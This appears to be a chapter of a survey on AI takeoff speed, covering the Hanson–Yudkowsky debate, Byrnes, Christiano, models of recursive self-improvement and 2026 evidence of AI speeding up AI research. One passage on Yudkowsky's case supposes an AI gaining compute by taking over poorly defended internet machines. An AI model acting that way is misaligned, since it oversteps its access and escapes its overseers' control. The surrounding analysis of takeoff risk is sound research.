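LeCun has argued that language models can't reach the intelligence of a cat. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 as ruling out human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". His objection still holds as a description of robots. No household robot is as competent all round as a child clearing a table. Even a robot that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks will complete ten in a row only about a third of the time.

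LeCun's explanation is harder to assess. The Decoder reports his view that "tokenizing the world" won't produce general intelligence. A model can predict text by giving a probability to every possible next token, of which there may be 100,000. But even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions. Most of the detail in the next video frame is also unpredictable and irrelevant, so the world models at his AMI Labs predict an abstract description instead.

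Robot models have partly avoided this problem by not predicting the world. Gato predicted text and actions but never images, and flow matching removes the need to cut movements into discrete symbols. However, π0.7 offers some support for LeCun's belief that prediction matters. It uses a second network to generate images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues found these images critical when they asked a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what it had always seen. But the second network predicts whole images, which LeCun considers wasteful, and it started from an ordinary image generator.

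LeCun is right, in a strict sense, that human intelligence only looks general. There are $2^{400}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, so there are $2^{2^{400}}$ ways to answer a yes-or-no question about every one. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{12}}$ of these, a vanishingly small share. The same applies to a brain. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A finite system can't master every conceivable task, but it can still learn an enormous range of the tasks people care about. For the "solve intelligence" strategy, Hassabis has the stronger argument, because a household robot needs to handle objects such as cups and shirts and doesn't need to master arbitrary patterns of pixels.

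The two men disagree less about existing systems. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called these systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

### Missing data or a missing algorithm

Robots may lag because the learning method works but they have too little data, or because the method itself is wrong for the physical world. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours can support either explanation. At 16 waking hours a day, they amount to about 17 years, which is more experience than any small child has had, yet the child is far more capable. But language models are trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person has met by the age of 20. If gradient descent needs a similar ratio to learn movement, robots have had only a small fraction of the data they need.

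The hours are not quite comparable, because a child chooses what to try and feels the result, while Xiaomi's model learned from recordings of people. Evolution also prepared the child's brain for movement, as both Zador and Sutskever accept.

Astra's results fit the missing-data explanation fairly well. Text and pictures contain a great deal about what to do with a set of tubes but very little about how hard to push them, and Astra fails mostly at the pushing. Yu and colleagues' real-robot test complicates this explanation. In ten attempts to plug in a charger, the system with the small model succeeded four times and the one with the huge model nine times, and the improvement came during insertion. π0.5's vision-language model, which is small but had trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded eight times with the same movement network. Ten trials are too few to distinguish eight successes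 from nine, but the results suggest that more robot data and better general pretraining can each improve precise movement.

The rate of improvement would be more informative than any single score. In Xiaomi's experiment, the failure rate fell from 47 to 31 to 25 per cent as the data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or by about 19 per cent with each doubling. If that continued, cutting failures to 1 per cent would take around 800 million hours of data, which a company could collect only after putting about a million robots to work. A method that halved the failure rate with each doubling would need about 500,000 hours. Three measurements on four chores are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but the comparison shows that the amount of data needed depends heavily on how much each doubling reduces failures.

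Researchers could separate the explanations by training a current vision-language-action model and a rival, such as LeCun's kind of world model, on the same recordings, with the same compute and robots, and repeating this with several amounts of data. If both improved at the same rate, data would be the main constraint, and a better method would only give a head start. If the rival's failures fell faster with each doubling of the data, the current algorithm would be the problem. The test should include precise work and unfamiliar tasks, because current methods already do well at familiar chores in new rooms.

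Physical Intelligence has run a small experiment of this kind on laundry. Its researchers trained models on growing collections of folding data in which the average quality fell as the size rose. Models trained without labels for speed and quality could get worse as the data grew, while those trained with the labels could tell good folding from bad and kept improving. The learning algorithm was still gradient descent, so this doesn't support LeCun's larger claim. But it means that the amount of data a robot needs isn't fixed, and that a flat curve can result from a fixable fault in the training recipe.

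## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: does a simple algorithm mean a sudden takeoff?

If a better training recipe can get more out of the same data, a good enough learning algorithm might take AI from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. Yudkowsky has long argued that this could happen within weeks or hours, inside a single project. He debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson, mostly in blog posts in late 2008, and the exchange fills much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Foom* is their word for an AI's ability rising rapidly until it far exceeds everything around it.

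### From a simple core to a sudden takeoff

A simple core of intelligence doesn't by itself imply a sudden takeoff in one place. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on several other claims:

1. A few insights, and not a mass of detail, separate existing AI from general intelligence.
2. Ability rises steeply once the last of those insights is in place.
3. The necessary computers and data already exist, so nobody has to wait for new factories or slow experiments.
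4. The AI can improve itself, and its improvements lead to further ones faster than diminishing returns set in.
5. Other projects can't copy or buy the advance before the leader is out of reach.

Takeoff would be sudden even without self-improvement if capabilities rose steeply enough. But if rivals can copy the advance, the whole industry takes off together and no single project wins.

### Yudkowsky's case

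Yudkowsky's main precedent is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have brains with similar overall anatomy, yet only humans build cities and rockets. In the 2008 debate he took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, at which a few final changes turn a mediocre design into an amazing one. He called it only a light suggestion, because a few million years is enough time for many changes. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one change led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other individuals may have helped human ancestors to model themselves.

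Yudkowsky expected AI to need few insights, about ten according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions. He also thought computers were already fast enough. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion cycles a second. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's, though he admitted he had no real numbers to support this.

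An AI that did need more compute could rent it, or take over poorly defended machines on the internet. Suppose its planned improvements would take fifty years with its current compute. If ten thousand times as much compute made it only ten times faster, they would take five years, and every later improvement would also run on the bigger system.

Self-improvement then changes the shape of the curve. If people improve an AI at a constant rate $m$, its ability after time $t$ is $y = mt$, a straight line. If the AI does the work and its speed depends on its own ability, then

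$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = e^{mt}$$

when ability starts at 1. This is the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Yudkowsky thought that real self-improvement would probably fizzle out or explode, like a pile of uranium that is either below or above the critical size. If each round of improvements makes possible another round 80 per cent as large, all the rounds together add up to only five times the first. If each is 20 per cent larger than the last, the twenty-first is 38 times the size of the first.

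The uranium comparison makes moderate growth look less likely than it is. A project's easy improvements run out, so the ratio of each round's gains to the previous round's can start above one and gradually fall. Growth could then speed up for years without exploding.

### Hanson's case

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly improves its tools, uses them to make better tools, and then suddenly emerges to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help to build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the coming technology years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson argued that this was because effective tools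 need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

Hanson also thought that most of an intelligent system's power comes from accumulated content, which included both facts and whatever directs the system's attention to useful patterns. A baby has a good learning system, but it also inherits expectations about the world, and adults then spend years teaching it. According to the review of his and Yudkowsky's predictions, Hanson argued in 2011 that a group of people given better brains and left in a forest would still be outcompeted by the rest of humanity.

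In answer to the chimpanzee argument, Hanson argued that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the human brain's innovations because genes don't cross between species. Firms, however, copy each other, hire each other's staff and buy each other's parts, so a firm with a new idea rarely stays far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects used such different designs that they couldn't exchange what their systems had learned. Two AIs that each formed a concept of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages. Hanson answered that most new technologies start out in a wide variety of designs and then settle on a standard one.

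Yudkowsky also replied that even if AIs traded improvements freely, people couldn't install a better cortex in their own heads. Trade might therefore keep one AI from dominating the others and still leave humans behind all of them. This is a better reply than the one about incompatible designs.

### AlphaGo Zero in 2017

AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go in three days without any human games, restarted the argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He read Hanson as saying that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also hadn't needed a market of firms supplying specialised parts. Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, and none of them had improved its own design. Yudkowsky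 admitted he hadn't expected this and had lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that powerful simple tools exist. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression, a basic statistical method, predicts better than people do in many situations. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. The debate was about whether one small system could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought that such breadth would still need complex combinations of many tools.

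Hanson was right about breadth, since AlphaGo Zero could play only Go. But the program weakens his claim about content, because it shows that a learner doesn't need human knowledge where it can easily generate its own experience. By contrast, DeepMind's later program for *StarCraft II*, a video game with hidden information and far more kinds of action, started by learning from human games.

### Scoring the debate against language models

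Language models are a fairer test because they are broad. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what had happened about fifteen years later, when GPT-4 was new. The table lists its main verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
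| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will an improvement in one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on compute? | Algorithms | More weight on compute | Hanson |
| Does AI need the content that people have accumulated? | Little of it | A great deal | Unclear |

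The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Several readers disagreed about knowledge sharing between models, because laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch and can't transfer one language model's internal knowledge directly into another. But models can share knowledge through their outputs. For example, Huan and colleagues' model learned from a stronger model's solutions. Hanson's view on this question has looked better with time.

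One reader divided the credit differently, saying that Yudkowsky was right about very general AI arriving early and Hanson was right about the importance of compute, huge investment and large projects that sell their products. That seems the fairest short verdict. In 2008 Hanson wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Pretraining comes close to what he ruled out, and it has produced models that do research mathematics. But the raw data is an enormous amount of human writing, so these models learned from it the content that he said they would need.

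The market in parts now also exists. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks for the laboratories. Hanson expected roughly this kind of trade, but the laboratories use what they buy to train a single model.

No laboratory has gained a large lead over the others so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both solved famous open problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. This is evidence against a local takeoff under present conditions. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if one laboratory's AI took over most of its research and the laboratory kept the results secret.

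### Drexler's services and Christiano's worse versions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services could provide very broad ability without one very broad agent. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. One of the services would develop new ones. If a customer needed something that no existing service could do, this service would gather data, train a system, test it and add it to the collection.

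In Drexler's scheme, AI research can become largely automatic, and so very fast, without any single system rewriting itself. The improvement happens across the whole collection of AI services and the organisations that run them. The biomedical agent Biomni somewhat resembles such a collection, but the language model at its centre is much broader than a typical Drexler service, and training one model on many tasks has often been cheaper than building a separate system for each. Drexler shows that general capability doesn't have to be in a single system, though developers may still prefer to build it that way.

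Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, took over Hanson's side of the argument about speed. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" as reviving some of Hanson's points and adding new ones. Christiano's central argument is that a slightly worse version of any powerful system usually comes first, because many people want the benefits and someone builds the system as soon as it is barely worth having. An AI that is mediocre at AI research should therefore come before an excellent one, and it will already have sped up research and changed the economy by the time the excellent one arrives.

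Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, and predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even in a gradual takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

He also answers the chimpanzee argument. Evolution didn't select for the ability to produce technology, so early improvements in the relevant abilities may have gone largely unused until humans came along. AI developers look for useful abilities at every stage, so they should find them earlier. Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in 2008, when he wrote that if humans pulled ahead partly because they became more curious, AI development wouldn't have to show the same jump.

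Christiano's argument works only if the worse version is useful. Half a bridge carries no traffic, however many people want to cross the river.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Language models have been useful for years, which fits Christiano's view. But Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects superintelligence to come from something other than language models (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks that the human cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, that nobody has discovered it, and that language models don't have it. The evidence that the cortex is so uniform is weaker than he suggests.

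Language models reach human-level knowledge early because they imitate human text, and Byrnes expects them to stall near that level. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so it would attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't. By then, its development would be almost finished. He guesses that going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take zero to two years and at most 30 person-years of research.

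Byrnes also thinks the new algorithm would need so little compute that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and perhaps even train it. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so ten of them could finish in about 23 days at full speed. With 100,000 of them, training would take a little over three minutes if the work could be divided perfectly. Whoever found the algorithm could therefore make the system much larger almost at once.

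Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky on self-improvement, which he considers possible but unnecessary for a sudden takeoff. He thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at everything else, so the critical jump would already have happened. His case for a local takeoff, in which one group pulls ahead of the rest, is weaker. Low costs would let a small group succeed unnoticed, but he also expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known. The first group's lead would then depend on keeping a fairly simple method secret.

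### Replies to Byrnes

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied Christiano's argument to the new algorithm, whose first version he argued would be inefficient. If that version needed a thousand times more compute than the finished one, by Byrnes's figures it would need about as much as GPT-4, which large laboratories can easily afford. Someone should therefore be able to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt also noted that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years to make them as good as they are now.

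Another reader argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain must consist of many innovations, each useful when it was added. If there are twenty, researchers might discover a few, get a weak or expensive AI, and then work for years on the rest. A third reader objected that copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that nothing moves until the last part is in. Byrnes similarly answered that a half-finished AI would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would call it impressive.

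Some objections concern the compute estimate. One reader pointed out that storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take about 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Byrnes could answer that a computer may not need a number for every synapse, but his estimate is a guess about how the brain computes, and nobody has built anything that confirms it.

Later events have also weakened part of Byrnes's case. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, since it might have had a short proof that nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude is very long even in its shortened form, though a simpler one may exist, so the comparison could still hold. But OpenAI's October results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's prediction that language models would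 remain research aids, like search engines, and never become autonomous researchers. If models can do the same in AI research, they may help to find the new algorithm, and they would already have changed the world a great deal by the time it arrived.

### "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

Many people believe that AI needs a new *paradigm*, a basic approach as different from language models as those were from earlier AI. Unlike Byrnes, most of them find the idea reassuring. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that it shouldn't be. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. In one common version,

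$$P(\text{no successor within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of no equally important discovery within three years is 75 per cent (9/12). That leaves a 25 per cent chance of one by 2029. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in a little over five years. The rule uses no knowledge of AI, so these figures mainly show that it isn't safe to assume a long wait.

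Even the leaders of the current approach expect such a discovery. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman betting on a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on earlier networks.

A new paradigm also needn't take long to produce results once it is discovered. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says laboratories spent most of that time scaling up, and the big computers needed for that now exist. He expects laboratories to keep scaling language models as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about, after which progress will resume at about the same speed.

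His point about existing computers is convincing, but it fits badly with his expectation of steady progress. On those computers, an algorithm only slightly better than the old one would allow progress to continue smoothly, while one a thousand times more efficient would allow the sudden jump that Byrnes predicts. Past trends can't show which is more likely, because they describe the algorithms people have already found.

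### Simple, general and sudden

Actual technologies don't follow the pattern that both sides have tended to assume, in which a simple method means sudden progress and a complicated one means gradual progress.

| Technology | Method | Range of tasks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Simple | One game | Sudden: from random moves to superhuman play within three days |
| AlphaFold 2 | Complicated | Protein structures | Sudden: a median error about a third of the next best system's |
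| Pretraining of language models | Simple | Very broad | Gradual: about 16 per cent less loss for each tenfold increase in size |
| Passenger aircraft | Complicated | Transport | Gradual: many small refinements over decades |

None of these is both broad and sudden, the combination Yudkowsky and Byrnes predict. Their main precedent is human evolution, where the sudden change took a few million years.

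Whether a simple method improves suddenly depends heavily on how much compute each step needs and how much is already available. Greenblatt estimated the compute needed for progress in Go, measuring skill in standard deviations, which reflect how widely players differ. He put a skilled player 2 above the median and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it. AlphaGo Zero gained between 2 and 4 for each tenfold increase in compute, so he thought going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same 5.5 gain would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

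If a laboratory's compute grew tenfold every two years, a 30-fold increase would take three years and a 38,000-fold increase about nine. But a laboratory that had tested its algorithm on ten chips and already owned 380,000 could make the 38,000-fold increase in a single training run.

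## Takeoff speed with current systems

A laboratory can train a stronger model by buying more chips or by finding a more efficient algorithm. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as ten times the hardware. Forecasters therefore combine the two into one quantity, *effective compute*, which is the compute a laboratory would need to match its current results with its old algorithms.

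Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast this quantity grows from three trends of the past decade. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do. Together, these give growth of 11.25 times a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, the 38,000-fold increase that Greenblatt thinks AI needs to go from skilled to strongly superhuman would take a little over four and a half years.

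Forecasts of this kind assume that a better algorithm improves everything a model does, as more chips would. But a new training technique that helps only with code adds no effective compute for other work, such as medicine.

When effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability may grow more slowly. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, ability rises linearly, by one step a year. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it rises exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between. They add that growth could be faster than in either case if AI speeds up the research that produces better algorithms.

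### The feedback model

Economists describe this loop with a simple model. Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning the efficiency of the best algorithms, and $E$ the total research effort so far. Then

$$S = E^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = S$$

In the first equation, software efficiency doubles $r$ times each time total research effort doubles. In the second, AI does the research, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research a month on the same chips.

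Each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, because the easiest ideas go first. But research also goes twice as fast by then. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If $r = 2$, the next three take 8.5, 6.0 and 4.2 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. No real system can double infinitely often, so even with a high $r$ the curve would eventually flatten. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes 12 months, which is the steady exponential growth of Yudkowsky's reinvested interest. If $r = 0.5$, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress fades unless people add chips or researchers.

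### Estimates of $r$

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought made this parameter central to the debate in 2025 by asking whether $r$ would be above 1 once AI had fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, author of the scenario *AI 2027*, uses growth equations of the same family. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes a simplified version of the project's model, with eight parameters, in *Notes*, its collection of short research updates. This version predicts that AI will be doing 99 per cent of AI research and development around 2032.

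*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate $r$ from history. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and compute for experiments, have each tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1. But it also lists several other published estimates of efficiency growth, which give values of $r$ that imply very different takeoffs.

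| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 39 months | 128 months |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| 3 times (pretraining, the figure they use) | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 8.4 months | 5.8 months |

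In each row of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months. Measurements of past progress can therefore support anything from a rapid stall to a rapid explosion. An earlier survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI also found the evidence mixed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a best estimate for $r$ of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The best estimate is just above the threshold of 1, but a sudden takeoff requires $r$ to be well above 1. In the simple model with $r$ at 1.07, if software efficiency first doubled in 12 months, the next two doublings would take 11.5 and 11.0 months. The doubling time would take more than eleven years to fall to six months, and by then software would be about 40,000 times as efficient as at the start.

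### Uneven ability

AI speeds up some parts of AI research much more than others, but the simple model treats research as one kind of work. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, research takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes only about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90 per cent took no time, research would go only ten times as fast.

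Tadepalli's model allows for this. Standard growth models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do at first. Acceleration then sustains itself only if AI becomes efficient fast enough to supply ever more research labour from the same chips, and takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't delay the rest.

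He estimates the second condition from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. The return for this condition is about 3.45, on the same scale as $r$, so efficiency, which improves more slowly, is more likely to be the obstacle. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The 49 per cent therefore mostly reflects uncertainty outside the laboratories about efficiency.

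Uneven ability could also make progress come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI researchers cut one of them to a tenth of its compute. The total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement in the same process lowers it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this, because AI is better at improvements that a computer can test with little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, than at redesigning the network. Some of these easily tested improvements are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

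### Bottlenecks and the need for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold back the loop:

- **Human labour**, if AI can do most of the research but lacks the judgement to choose what to work on.
- **Compute for experiments**, because researchers have to test their ideas.
- **Compute for running the AI researchers** themselves.
- **Data**, if models run short of good material to learn from.
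- **Compute for training**, if new algorithms pay off only in larger models. There is some evidence of this, since measured efficiency gains have been larger at frontier scale than in small models.

The dispute has centred on whether the compute needed for experiments would limit how much AI researchers could speed up progress. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no chips would have many more ideas but no more compute to test them. Optimists answer that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones.

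Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, and they used how far the laboratories shifted their spending towards it to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*. A value above 1 means more thinking can make up for a lack of compute, and a value below 1 means compute eventually becomes the limit.

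Their first model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In their second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. That model gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra thinking is almost worthless without extra experiments. The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

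The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used one third as much compute for research as for training. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't change the results, but they could change a lot if the ratio rose over the decade.

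Most forecasters assume something between the extremes. If thinking and experiments matter equally and neither fully replaces the other, ten times as much thinking with the same chips makes research about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten).

### "The Goodhart Singularity"

All these models estimate how fast AI could improve its own algorithms. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that such improvement wouldn't soon make AI superhuman at other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that something stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests but do less well than expected in the outside world.

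Reed argues that models become good at what they have practised, and that for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. The internet contains millions of programs, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more sample-efficient algorithm wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

Reed has two objections to simulation, the obvious way round this. First, researchers in a data centre can't tell whether a simulation is accurate without real results to compare it with. METR found, for example, that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular automatic test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows which product people will prefer until they can buy it, so no simulator can contain the answer.

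He also considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little but able to learn extremely fast. He doubts that AI researchers could develop such a learner without testing it on a wide range of real problems. DeepMind's machine-made learning rule is some evidence against this, because a system developed it on simulated games and it also worked on others, including *NetHack*. But *NetHack* is also a game with a score, and a company's customers are much harder to simulate.

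The argument is most convincing for work such as management, diplomacy and sales, where the result depends on other people's reactions. It is weaker for engineering and much of science, where good simulations already exist. Laboratories can also learn about the world from how customers use the models they sell. This is consistent with Reed's main conclusion that progress outside coding will depend on how widely companies deploy AI and whether customers share their data. He believes superintelligence is possible and expects it to arrive more slowly and more visibly than in the usual story.

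### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published a record of pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce the groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to this record. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February it fell by about 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes just under one at the new rate. Scaling laws instead predict that steady growth in compute will bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

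One possible cause of the drop is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but Pachocki's forecast is weak evidence for this. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and the drop has already happened.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The bend in METR's graph comes at about the same time as a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ideas that people had developed at the usual speed, and use the larger computers it had bought in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and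 GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for a large training run, since outsiders estimate that the largest take three to four months.

This fits the record well, as the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 after the long flat stretch that Mowshowitz noticed. The ratio of seven is so high partly because it compares the recent drop with a period when pretraining had stalled. The measurements may exaggerate it further. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record doesn't correct for this. The newer system uses fewer tokens for the same text, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

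Some of the acceleration is probably real, and AI may have contributed to it. The loss record alone isn't enough to tell how much, because the line would bend the same way whether AI was speeding up the laboratory or the laboratory was catching up after a stall. Later results could distinguish the two, since catching up ends when the old ideas run out, while a strong feedback loop would keep making the line steeper.

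### Anthropic's faster progress

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

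*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the assessment's two main findings. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI's contribution to research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

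Cotra points out that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute normally grows 11.25-fold a year, with 3.75-fold coming from chips and spending and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth, or about 127-fold, into one. If chips and spending still supply 3.75-fold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 34-fold, which is equivalent to about 3.2 years of normal progress on algorithms. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 years.

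Ideas have to be tested, so progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, making algorithms advance two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

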